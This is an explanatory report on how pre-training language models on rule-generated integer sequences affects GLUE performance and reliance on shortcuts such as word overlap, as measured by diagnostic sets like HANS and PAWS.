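# Spurious correlations in language models pre-trained on synthetic data without natural language

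## Background: pre-training, fine-tuning and shortcuts

Synthetic pre-training means training a language model, before it receives any real text, on sequences that a computer program generates by simple rules and that contain no natural language. Researchers use it mainly to study where the benefits of pre-training come from. If a model gains something from strings of meaningless integers, the gain must come from more abstract structure than words or facts about the world. Chiang and Lee (2021) applied the method to English tasks in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*. Models that started on certain integer sequences did better on the tasks than models with no pre-training, but some of these models got almost every item wrong on a test set designed to expose reliance on a superficial cue.

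### Tokens, embeddings and the transformer

A language model takes a sequence of integers as input. To turn text into integers, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and its tokenizer splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". Synthetic pre-training is possible because the model can also take integers generated by a rule as input.

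The model converts each integer into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that training adjusts. An embedding acquires everything it represents during training. The integer for "judge", for example, contains no information about courts.

The embeddings then pass through a transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. Its central operation is self-attention. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are themselves vectors. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at all positions, scales the results, turns them into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and keys of length $d_k$, this is

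$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A large weight means that one token's new vector draws heavily on another token. Each layer does this calculation several times in parallel, and a model stacks many layers. Self-attention connects any two positions in a single step, however far apart they are, so a word in one sentence can be compared directly with the same word in another. The formula ignores token order, so order information comes only from a separate position signal that the designers add to each embedding.

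### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A new network starts with random weights. Pre-training adjusts them to useful values by training the network to predict tokens in a sequence, which needs no human labels because the sequence itself contains the right answers. In next-token prediction, the model assigns every vocabulary item a probability of coming next, given the preceding tokens. In masked-token prediction, some tokens are replaced with blanks, and the model predicts them from the context on both sides. For the sentence "my dog is hairy", a next-token model receives "my dog is" and should give "hairy" a high probability. A masked-token model receives "my dog is [blank]", along with any text that follows the blank.

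*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the masked form. It picks 15% of tokens at random for prediction. It replaces most of these with a special mask symbol, but swaps one in ten of them for a random token and leaves another one in ten unchanged, because the mask symbol never appears when the model is used on a real task. Neither form depends on meaning, so any sequence with some regularity can serve as training data. Chiang and Lee ran masked-token prediction on integers in the same way that others run it on Wikipedia.

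Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on labelled examples of one task. For a task about two sentences, BERT takes both as one sequence with a separator between them, so that attention runs across the pair. The sequence begins with a special symbol, and the model's final vector for that symbol, C, serves as a summary of the input. The researcher adds a classifier, which is a matrix W with one row of weights per label. The model multiplies C by W to get a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. In the smaller version of BERT, where C has 768 entries, a task with three labels adds only 2,304 parameters to the existing 110 million or so. But fine-tuning updates all the parameters, old and new, so it can overwrite the values learned in pre-training.

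Researchers measure the benefit of pre-training by comparing a pre-trained model with a from-scratch model, which has the same architecture but begins the task with random weights. The benefit can be large. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, pre-training on web text raised the average score on a set of English tasks from 66.2 to 83.3.

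### The GLUE tasks

That set of tasks was GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) put nine existing English datasets under a single scoring system, with the average across tasks as the main score. Five of the nine recur in research on synthetic pre-training. In the table, the examples come from the T5 paper and the training set sizes from Chiang and Lee.

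| Task | What the model has to decide | Example | Right answer | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Are two questions from the website Quora paraphrases? | "What attributes would have made you highly desirable in ancient Rome?" and a question about how a newcomer can join an IT company | No | 363,000 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | "Where did Jebe die?" and a sentence which ends by reporting that "Jebe died on the road back to Samarkand" | Yes | 104,000 |
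| MNLI | Does one sentence (the premise) entail another (the hypothesis), contradict it, or neither? | Premise: a speaker from Saint Louis remembers the Cardinals as mostly a losing team. Hypothesis: "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won." | Contradiction | 393,000 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences in meaning, on a scale up to 5? | "Representatives for Puretunes could not immediately be reached for comment Wednesday." and "Puretunes representatives could not be located Thursday to comment on the suit." | 3.25 | 5,700 |
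| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | Praise for a director who "artfully bends technical know-how to the service of psychological insight" | Positive | 67,000 |

The tasks use different metrics. QNLI, MNLI and SST-2 use accuracy, and guessing gets about 50% on QNLI and SST-2 but only a third on MNLI, which has three labels. STS-B uses the correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings. In QQP, 63% of pairs are not paraphrases, so Chiang and Lee report an F1 score, which balances missed paraphrases against false alarms. QNLI labels a "yes" as *entailment*, a term borrowed from MNLI.

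*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the GLUE average rose from 70.0 at the benchmark's launch to 83.9 by May 2019, and puts human performance at 87.1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the benchmark as effectively solved within about two years. Models took little longer to surpass human performance on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. GLUE scores no longer distinguish the strongest models, but they can still separate small models that differ only in what they trained on first, which is how research on synthetic pre-training uses them.

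### Spurious correlation, shortcut and intended rule

Lexical overlap, the share of words that two paired sentences have in common, is the cue that comes up most often in this research. Someone who read no English could get the Quora and Jebe examples in the table right by counting shared words. The two Quora questions have no words in common, and the right answer is no. The question about Jebe shares his name with the sentence that answers it, and the right answer is yes.

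*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives a pair of examples in which word overlap fails as a cue. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both premises contain the same words, including every word of the hypothesis, so a model that counts shared words must give the same answer for both and get one wrong.

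Three terms describe what is going on here.

- A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. High overlap tends to go with entailment, though entailment is a matter of who paid whom.
- A *shortcut* is a decision rule, used by a model, that rests on such a link: "if all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise, answer entailment".
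- The *intended rule* is the one that defines the task and holds outside the training data too. For MNLI, the premise has to make the hypothesis true.

McCoy and colleagues measured how strong the link is in MNLI. They found 2,158 training pairs with full overlap that are labelled entailment and 261 that are not, so the shortcut gives the right label for about 89% of the pairs it applies to. The 261 are counterexamples, meaning pairs where the spurious feature is present but the usual label is wrong. Even these may do little to discourage the shortcut, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model could fit those pairs by learning a second cue about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

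Ordinary testing does not reveal a shortcut that also works on the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a small network has to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the problem using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned location. It did very well on a standard test set, made up of held-out examples from the same source as the training data, because the shapes followed the same pattern there. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, its performance fell to chance. Detecting the shortcut requires a diagnostic test set, in which the shortcut and the intended rule give different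 answers.

Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut in the toy problem, because its design makes it largely insensitive to where an object appears in the picture. Several rules fit the data, and the network's architecture helped determine which one it learned, which matters for pre-training.

### A correlation in the data is not yet a shortcut

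A feature *a* correlates with a label *y* in a dataset whenever P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*), which anyone can check without training a model. A model trained on the dataset does not necessarily rely on the feature, and only an experiment on that model can show whether it does.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, ran such experiments on MNLI. The word "never", for example, has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, meaning the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present. For ten such cues, they had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove the cue but keep the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but had a different pre-training run, depended on six. Neither model used the cue that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise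 with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though its odds ratio was 10.01.

A rewrite can change more than the cue, and where several cues occurred together, it removed them all, so the measured effects are upper bounds for each cue. Still, both models were fine-tuned on the same labelled data, so if they relied on different cues, the difference probably comes from pre-training.

Some strong correlations are not spurious. In film reviews, words of praise predict a positive label because the task measures praise. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their test on sentiment data as a control and found no shortcuts, although the word-label correlations were high.

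### Two meanings of "synthetic data"

"Synthetic data" now usually means text written by one language model and used to train another. Such text is full of natural language, and the worry is that it may pass on the habits of the model that wrote it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this with machine-written MNLI examples in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* Contrary to their expectation, the examples did not consistently strengthen the overlap shortcut.

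This report uses "synthetic data" in its older, narrower sense of sequences that are generated by a rule and contain no words. "Synthetic pre-training" always means pre-training on these sequences. A model cannot learn habits about English from them because they contain no English.

This makes Chiang and Lee's result puzzling, because their models acquired a bias about words despite seeing only integers in pre-training. For fine-tuning, each integer's embedding was assigned to an unrelated English token. The embedding for 0 might become the one for "is", and the embedding for 1 the one for "it". No knowledge of any word could have carried over from pre-training.

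A model pre-trained on integer sequences still sees English during fine-tuning, in tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, and those pairs contain the spurious correlation. To use the overlap shortcut, the model only has to detect that the same token occurs on both sides of the separator, without knowing what "judge" or "paid" means. Integer sequences can in principle train that skill as well as English can. It is unclear how much each stage of training contributes to the bias. If the bias comes entirely from the fine-tuning data, a model trained from scratch on that data should show it too. If pre-training on integers made overlap easier to pick up than the intended rule, the bias should vary with the kind of sequence used in pre-training.

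## What a model learns from sequences that contain no language

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTM language models on piano music, Java code and strings of paired integers, then measured how well the models could predict Spanish. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. After the first stage of training, they froze the LSTM's weights and trained only the word embeddings on Spanish text. The embeddings could encode information about individual Spanish words, but any ability to connect one word with another had to come from the music, code or integers.

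Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Models first trained on random Spanish words, drawn with their natural frequencies, reached a perplexity of 493. Training first on music gave 256, on the paired integers about 170, on Java code 139 and on English 85. The music corpus has only 310 distinct tokens, none of them words, so the improvement over random words must come from how its tokens relate to each other.

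In the integer strings, every integer appeared twice. In one version, the pairs nested like brackets. In the other, pairs could cross, because the program sampled the distance between the two copies from the distances between related words in Spanish. An LSTM trained on the nested strings reached a perplexity of 171, and one trained on the crossing strings reached 170. The crossing strings are nearly identical to the random corpus except for the repetition, which alone cut perplexity by more than 320 points. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky inferred that looking back at one relevant token is about as useful to an LSTM as handling nested structure.

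Freezing the network shows clearly where the useful structure came from, but people rarely use pre-trained models that way. Chiang and Lee fine-tuned all the weights, which makes it harder to tell which abilities remain from pre-training. But fine-tuning also introduces labelled data with its spurious correlations, which predicting Spanish text does not involve.

### Chiang and Lee's artificial datasets

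The model was a reduced version of RoBERTa with eight layers and 41 million parameters. Each synthetic corpus had about 100 million tokens, in sequences of 100 to 120. The synthetic vocabulary, made up of 29,995 integers and five special symbols, was the same size as the English vocabulary used for fine-tuning, so each integer's embedding could be reused for one English token. Chiang and Lee tried assigning integers to English tokens at random and by frequency rank, and their findings held either way.

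They wrote programs for six types of sequence. The examples below are shortened to eight tokens.

| Dataset | How the program makes a sequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Draws every integer with equal probability | 20417 883 15096 27730 4102 9958 11673 26041 |
| Uni-gram | Draws integers with the frequencies of English tokens, so a few of them recur constantly | 3 0 211 0 7 5840 3 19 |
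| Bi-gram | Draws each integer according to the one before it, so that neighbouring pairs are as frequent as in English | 88 5 0 914 36 5 0 2207 |
| Flat Parentheses | Draws half the integers it needs, duplicates each one and shuffles the result | 42 7 9 42 315 7 315 9 |
| Nesting Parentheses | Opens and closes pairs of integers so that the pairs never cross | 7 42 42 9 9 7 315 315 |
| Shuffle-4 | Takes runs of four consecutive integers and shuffles each run | 310 308 311 309 52 55 53 54 |

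The Uniform, Uni-gram and Bi-gram datasets test whether a model benefits from learning how often tokens, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, occur. The other three contain longer-range dependencies.

Two tokens have an *explicit dependency* if you can determine one from the other. Both Parentheses datasets are built from such pairs. If the second 42 in the Flat example is hidden, the model can recover it because 42 is the only remaining integer without a partner. Versions of the Flat dataset differ in the maximum distance between partners. In Flat-128, a pair can span the whole sequence, while in Flat-2, each integer is repeated immediately.

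Nesting Parentheses uses a stack, a pile from which the program can only take the top item. At each position, with probability 0.4, the program draws a new integer, writes it and pushes it onto the stack. Otherwise it pops the top integer and writes that. The example in the table comes from pushing 7 and then 42, popping 42, pushing and popping 9, popping 7, and finally pushing and popping 315. The push probability has to stay below one half, or the stack would tend to grow without limit.

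In an *implicit dependency*, a token depends on a group of neighbours, and no single neighbour is enough to predict it. Chiang and Lee give the example of someone who "can't believe" they spent two hours watching a certain kind of movie. The missing adjective is probably negative, but a reader needs most of the sentence to tell. Shuffle-N imitates this with blocks of N integers. Suppose the 308 in the Shuffle-4 example is hidden. Its neighbours 309, 310 and 311 together narrow the answer to 308 or 312, although none of them would do so alone. The model never needs tokens more than N − 1 positions away in either direction, so N controls the length of the dependency.

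### Gains on the GLUE tasks

Chiang and Lee fine-tuned each model with three random seeds on the five GLUE tasks described earlier and on a sixth, MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. MRPC has only about 3,600 training pairs. For comparison, they pre-trained the same architecture on English Wikipedia and on Kannada, a language of south-western India that puts the verb at the end of the sentence.

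The top row of the table gives the from-scratch model's scores, and the other rows give the gain or loss relative to those scores.

| Pre-training data | STS-B | QNLI | MRPC | MNLI | QQP | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 18.6 | 62.1 | 70.6 | 62.1 | 77.6 | 82.2 | 61.6 |
| English | +65.1 | +22.4 | +11.3 | +12.7 | +7.0 | +4.3 | +20.5 |
| Kannada | +55.0 | +14.7 | +8.5 | +5.6 | +4.2 | +0.3 | +14.7 |
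| Flat-128 | +58.5 | +16.0 | +7.5 | +4.1 | +2.2 | −1.1 | +14.5 |
| Shuffle-64 | +49.7 | +13.5 | +8.4 | +3.3 | +1.5 | −1.7 | +12.4 |
| Nesting | +43.4 | +17.3 | +3.2 | +6.3 | +3.3 | −1.1 | +12.0 |
| Shuffle-4 | +8.5 | +9.0 | +7.1 | +2.3 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +4.7 |
| Bi-gram | +5.0 | 0.0 | +7.7 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +2.2 |
| Uni-gram | +2.9 | −0.6 | +5.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +1.3 |
| Uniform | −1.3 | −1.7 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

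(The published from-scratch average is 61.6, although the six scores average 62.2. The gains are unaffected.)

Flat-128 did almost as well on average as Kannada, a human language. The most informative comparison is with Uni-gram, which draws integers from the same distribution. Flat-128 also writes each integer twice, and its average gain is 14.5, compared with 1.3 for Uni-gram. The frequencies of the integers seem to matter little, since the results did not differ significantly when the researchers built the Parentheses datasets from uniformly drawn integers instead.

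Uniform pre-training probably fails because context doesn't help the model predict a hidden token. The program draws each integer independently, so the best prediction is the same whatever surrounds the token. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022) tested this in *Pretraining with Artificial Language* by feeding sequences of random integers to several pre-trained networks and training simple classifiers to identify a token's neighbours from the network's output at that token. Networks pre-trained on independent tokens had learned to discard context, since their outputs preserved less information about the neighbours than those of networks with random weights.

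### Which structures transfer

Not every structured sequence helps. *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language* (Chiang and Lee, 2020) tested protein sequences and Java code, among other data, for pre-training a 110-million-parameter model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the from-scratch model averaged 0.54 across eight GLUE tasks. Pre-training on proteins gave 0.55 and Java 0.56, while nested integer pairs gave 0.66, just below Kannada's 0.67. Java had been the best non-linguistic corpus for predicting Spanish with a frozen LSTM, so a ranking from one experimental design may not carry over to another. The Java corpus was also less than half the size of the integer corpus. Proteins did poorly again in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), which reports that a transformer could not readily access their structure when each amino acid was one token.

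In the same early paper, random tokens improved the average to 0.58, but in the later study the improvement was roughly zero. The later result is more reliable because the early experiments used a single random seed for fine-tuning and included tasks later dropped as unstable.

It is unclear whether nesting adds anything to simple pairing. In Chiang and Lee's 2021 results, Nesting scored slightly below Flat-128. Ri and Tsuruoka argued that repeating the same integer imitates grammar poorly, because related words usually differ, as "I" and "am" do. When they used different opening and closing tokens in each pair, transformers pre-trained on nested pairs reached a perplexity of 161 on English, against 176 for crossing pairs. With identical tokens, crossing pairs gave the lower perplexity.

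Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, also used distinct opening and closing tokens, with a model the size of GPT-2, but found that crossing pairs transferred better than nested ones to English, Japanese and Basque. Unlike Ri and Tsuruoka, they matched the distances between paired tokens in the two corpora, so the advantage Ri and Tsuruoka found for nesting may have come partly from its shorter distances. The results may also differ because the studies trained different weights on natural language. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

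In the 2023 study, models pre-trained on either kind of structured corpus did much better than those pre-trained on random tokens. Models pre-trained on a corpus that repeated every block of ten random tokens fell in between. These results are consistent with the idea that models benefit from having to relate particular tokens to each other, whether or not the relations form a hierarchy.

Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025) combined explicit and implicit dependencies in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*. They generated crossing brackets but drew the brackets in each stretch of 16 tokens from eight consecutive types, an idea from Shuffle-N. After pre-training on these sequences, they trained only the embeddings on English children's stories. The combined data gave a prediction loss of 2.4, compared with 2.7 for crossing brackets alone and 2.8 for nested ones. A model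 trained entirely on English reached 1.2, so all three models pre-trained on brackets still predicted English much less accurately.

### Why some tasks gain and others do not

The gains in Chiang and Lee's table differ widely between tasks. The Flat-128 model gained 58.5 points on STS-B and 16.0 on QNLI, but lost 1.1 on SST-2. STS-B accounts for two thirds of its average improvement. Without STS-B, the average gain would be 5.7 points for Flat-128 and 11.5 for English.

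The tasks with large gains require a model to compare two sentences, whereas SST-2 presents only one. The paired integers plausibly taught the model to match tokens, which the overlap shortcut requires. Matching would not help with sentiment, which depends on knowing, for example, that "artfully" is praise. If that is what happened, a model could improve on QNLI without getting closer to the intended rule, and Chiang and Lee's robustness tests give some reason to suspect this.

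Other factors could also explain the pattern. STS-B has little training data and a from-scratch score of 18.6, which leaves much room for improvement. SST-2 starts at 82.2, and even English pre-training adds just 4.3 points. But the amount of training data cannot fully explain the pattern, because QNLI has more examples than SST-2 and still gained far more.

MNLI and QQP also compare two sentences, but Flat-128 gained only 4.1 and 2.2 points on them, which fits the inference less well. Both have very large training sets, so a from-scratch model may learn to match tokens during fine-tuning. Flat-128 recovered about 90% of the gain from English pre-training on STS-B and 71% on QNLI, but only about a third on MNLI and QQP. The rest of the gain presumably requires knowledge of English. Chiang and Lee did not test these explanations against each other.

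STS-B also complicates the finding that longer dependencies are better. Average gains rise steadily with dependency length, from 7.2 for Flat-2 to 14.5 for Flat-128, and from 4.7 for Shuffle-4 to 12.4 for Shuffle-64. In the Shuffle series, however, nearly all the improvement beyond N = 6 comes from STS-B, where the gain rises from 10.3 to 49.7. The average gain on the other five tasks stays around 5 points from Shuffle-6 to Shuffle-64.

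Chiang and Lee report that they do not know why STS-B responds so strongly to N. Long dependencies might help because corresponding words in a sentence pair lie a whole sentence apart, but then QNLI should show the same trend, and it does not. Flat-2 already gained 13.7 points on QNLI, although it never requires a model to look beyond the adjacent token. The larger QNLI training set may be enough for a model to extend what it learned from adjacent tokens to longer distances during fine-tuning, while the few thousand examples in STS-B are not.

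### Tracing which positions depend on each other

GLUE scores show that something transferred, but not what. Chiang and Lee therefore looked for habits from pre-training in the way the models process English. Their method uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $P(v)$ is the probability that a model gives to vocabulary item $v$ for a hidden token, the entropy of the prediction is

$$H(P) = -\sum_{v} P(v)\log P(v)$$

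Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on a few candidates and high when it spreads the probability widely.

Take a sentence of 21 tokens, whose middle token is number 11. The researchers hide token 14 and record the entropy of the model's prediction for it. Then they hide tokens 14 and 11 together and record the entropy of the prediction for token 14 again. If the model is much less certain the second time, it was relying on token 11. They repeat this for every position and pick the one where hiding the middle token, $m$, does the most damage:

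$$j^{*} = \arg\max_{j}\left[H\left(P_{\setminus\{m,j\}}\right) - H\left(P_{\setminus\{j\}}\right)\right]$$

Here $P_{\setminus\{j\}}$ is the prediction at position $j$ with only the token at $j$ hidden, and $P_{\setminus\{m,j\}}$ is the prediction at $j$ with the middle token hidden too. The position $j^{*}$ is the one whose prediction depends most on the middle token.

The researchers collected $j^{*}$ from many sentences in SQuAD, an English reading-comprehension dataset whose sentences are longer than those in GLUE. The distance between $j^{*}$ and the middle token reflected the rules of the synthetic data. For the Bi-gram model, $j^{*}$ was usually right beside the middle token. For Shuffle-4, it was mostly within three tokens on either side, the maximum distance between two tokens in a block of four. The Flat-4 model had a narrower spread than the Flat-6 model.

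Nesting Parentheses produced the most distinctive result, with counts that alternated between high and low from one distance to the next. Under the stack rule, only complete pairs can come between two matching tokens, so the number of tokens between them is always even and the distance from one to the other is always odd. English has no such rule, so the pattern must have come from pre-training.

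This is good evidence that models keep specific behaviors learned from the synthetic data when they process English, but it does not show that those behaviors cause the GLUE gains. The measure records only how far apart the dependent positions are, not whether the model predicts the right word or looks for matching tokens. A model could depend on the token exactly three positions away without getting anything useful from it.

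### Better starting weights as a rival explanation

Pre-training on almost any solvable task may simply leave the weights at a better scale for further training. In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) measured how much one simple task helps. They pre-trained a 60-million-parameter T5 model to copy a sequence without its duplicates, so that "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". On six downstream tasks, including summarisation and reading comprehension, this closed an average of 65% of the performance gap between a model trained from scratch and one pre-trained on natural text.

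They then discarded the trained weights and kept only the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix. Fresh random weights drawn with those values closed 39% of the gap. These weights cannot contain any procedure for finding duplicates, so well over half of the benefit came from a better starting scale.

Later experiments point to a larger role for learned structure. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the pre-trained weights within each layer, which preserves their scale but destroys their arrangement. Shuffling removed much of the benefit of pre-training for addition and a memory-recall task, but less of it for language modelling and sorting. A larger study from 2026, *Procedural Pretraining*, concludes that simple rescaling cannot explain the benefits.

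Chiang and Lee did not run such a control, so part of their GLUE gains may come from scale. Scale could differ between their datasets, since a model trained on Uniform has nothing to learn and its weights may have quite different statistics from a model trained on Flat-128. But scale cannot explain the alternating pattern in the Nesting model, which requires a particular arrangement of weights.

### Why the benefit disappears without the embeddings

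In a further experiment, reported in an appendix, Chiang and Lee kept the pre-trained transformer layers but replaced the embeddings with random ones before fine-tuning on GLUE. These models did no better than models trained from scratch.

It mattered that the embeddings came from pre-training, even though they had no English meaning and it did not matter which integer's embedding went to which English token. A likely reason is that the layers, including the matrices that compute queries and keys, adapt to the scale and arrangement of the embeddings they receive during pre-training. If those embeddings are replaced with vectors that have a different scale and arrangement, the matrices no longer produce useful attention weights.

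The effect also occurs in models pre-trained on natural language. In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) re-initialised the embeddings of a RoBERTa model fully pre-trained on English. When they fine-tuned the model directly, its STS-B score fell from 0.89 to 0.06, and its QNLI accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.54, close to chance. When they first trained it further on 15 million tokens of English with masked-token prediction, then fine-tuned it, the scores recovered to 0.77 and 0.82. The layers had therefore retained much of what was learned in pre-training, but labelled task data alone was not enough to learn new embeddings that the layers could use.

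Chiang and Lee's 2020 experiments with small vocabularies suggest that individual embeddings need to contain little information. Pre-training on nested data with only 50 distinct integers left most of the embedding table unused, and the model's average score was 0.54, no better than training from scratch. The researchers then overwrote the unused entries with copies of the 50 trained embeddings, so that hundreds of unrelated English tokens started with the same vector. The average rose to 0.62. Fine-tuning could differentiate the identical vectors as long as they started in a form the layers could use. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky used the same technique in 2023, when they filled a table of 50,257 English embeddings by sampling from 500 trained ones.

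More recent work limits how far the result generalises. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, pre-trained models on grids of cells that change step by step according to a hidden rule. They discarded the embeddings before a long stage of ordinary training on text, code or mathematics, and the models still ended with 4 to 6% lower perplexity than models without the synthetic stage. Resetting the attention weights reduced this benefit most. Billions of tokens of further training give a model far more opportunity to learn new embeddings than a few thousand labelled sentence pairs do.

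On some simple tasks, a model can do without its old embeddings even if it isn't trained on text afterwards. Shinnick and colleagues pre-trained a very small transformer to repeat its input, then tested it on recalling an item from a longer sequence. It scored 18.8% when they transferred the whole model, and 99.0% when they transferred only the attention layers and re-initialised everything else, including the embeddings. The task uses a far smaller vocabulary than English, so the model has much less to relearn. Because they also re-initialised the layers that process each position separately, the comparison cannot show whether the old embeddings themselves lowered the score.

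## Diagnostic test sets and how to read their scores

A model's QNLI score can rise because the model has learned to recognise answers or because it has only learned to match words. Researchers can distinguish between these with a diagnostic set, whose designers specify a shortcut in advance and collect items that the shortcut gets wrong and the intended rule gets right.

### Hard, noisy and perturbed sets

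Models also score badly on sets that are merely difficult. In adversarial filtering, designers run a model on candidate items and discard the ones it solves easily, without needing to know how it solves them. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) lists several sets built this way, including HellaSWAG, where scores started at 47% and later reached 93%. A low score on such a set shows that a model lacks something but not what it lacks, because nobody worked out beforehand which wrong answers a particular shortcut would produce.

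Designers of a diagnostic set also need to check how difficult it is. McCoy and colleagues, who built the diagnostic set HANS to test models trained on MNLI, gave part of it to 95 crowd workers. The workers averaged 76%, compared with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman found for the same population on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people. But the workers did about equally well when the right answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%). The models scored near 100% on the first kind of item and near 0% on the second, as someone using the overlap shortcut would.

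A noisy test set contains wrong labels. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI and found that every copy got the same 526 of the 9,815 development items wrong. Some of these items look mislabelled. In one, the premise gives the percentage of a company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis attributes the figure to a report that the premise does not mention. The official label is entailment, so a careful reader's answer would be marked wrong.

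To build an adversarially perturbed set, designers alter existing items in ways that should not change the right answer, such as replacing words or adding noise. They then check whether the model's predictions change. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) instead makes small changes that usually do alter the right answer. A perturbed set can still be diagnostic if the change targets a named shortcut. For example, an earlier test by Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowers their word overlap with the premise but leaves the label the same.

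Altering a dataset to remove one cue can leave or create others. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of VQA-CP, which redistributes the items of a visual question-answering dataset between training and test sets. VQA-CP turned out to be prone to spurious cues itself.

### PAWS: the same words in a different order

PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, targets the rule that two questions made of the same words are paraphrases. The rule works well on QQP. Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 QQP pairs with identical words, and 80% were paraphrases. The other 20% were too few for a test, so they generated more pairs.

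The program tags every word in a sentence with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. It uses the sequence of tags as a template and refills it with the sentence's own words, putting each one in a slot with a matching tag and using a language model to find the most natural result. For example, it turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" by swapping the two adjectives. If the new sentence is much less probable than the original, the program discards it. Only about 3% of candidates passed this stage.

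Annotators then corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five raters judged whether the sentences in each remaining pair were paraphrases. The dataset includes only pairs on which at least four raters agreed. One excluded pair consisted of questions about why 20th-century and 21st-century music differ so much, where swapping the centuries barely changes the meaning.

Word swapping mostly produces pairs that are not paraphrases. To balance the labels, the researchers also translated sentences into German and back, which often changes the word order but keeps the meaning. For example, this moved "in 1953" to the front of "The team also toured in Australia in 1953". They used back-translation only for the Wikipedia part of PAWS, because the translation systems handled Quora questions poorly. As a result, only 31.3% of the 12,665 pairs in the Quora part, PAWS-QQP, are paraphrases. The overlap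 shortcut gives the right answer for those pairs, so only the other 69% can show whether a model relies on it.

In the original 2019 experiments, BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on the 677 evaluation pairs of PAWS-QQP. All six models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored below 40%. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would get about 31%, so these results are close to what the shortcut would produce.

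BERT might have ranked the pairs correctly but used the wrong threshold between "yes" and "no". The area under the precision-recall curve can test this because it depends only on the ranking. A random ranking would score about 31, and BERT scored 35.1, so changing the threshold would not have helped much.

Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP to 85.0%, with no loss on QQP. A bag-of-words model, which has almost no information about word order, improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%. This is good evidence that PAWS-QQP measures sensitivity to word order.

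### HANS: three shortcuts for entailment

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) targets three shortcuts in natural language inference (NLI), the general name for tasks like MNLI. Each shortcut after the first is a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" whenever | An item where it works | An item where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
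| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The artist and the student called the judge." → "The student called the judge." | "The judges heard the actors resigned." → "The judges heard the actors." |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." → "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

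McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where it works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 items from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis because it was absurd, like a book reading a student. Each verb also occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in every construction where they tested it. Otherwise, a model could fail an item because it was never trained on "believe" followed by a clause.

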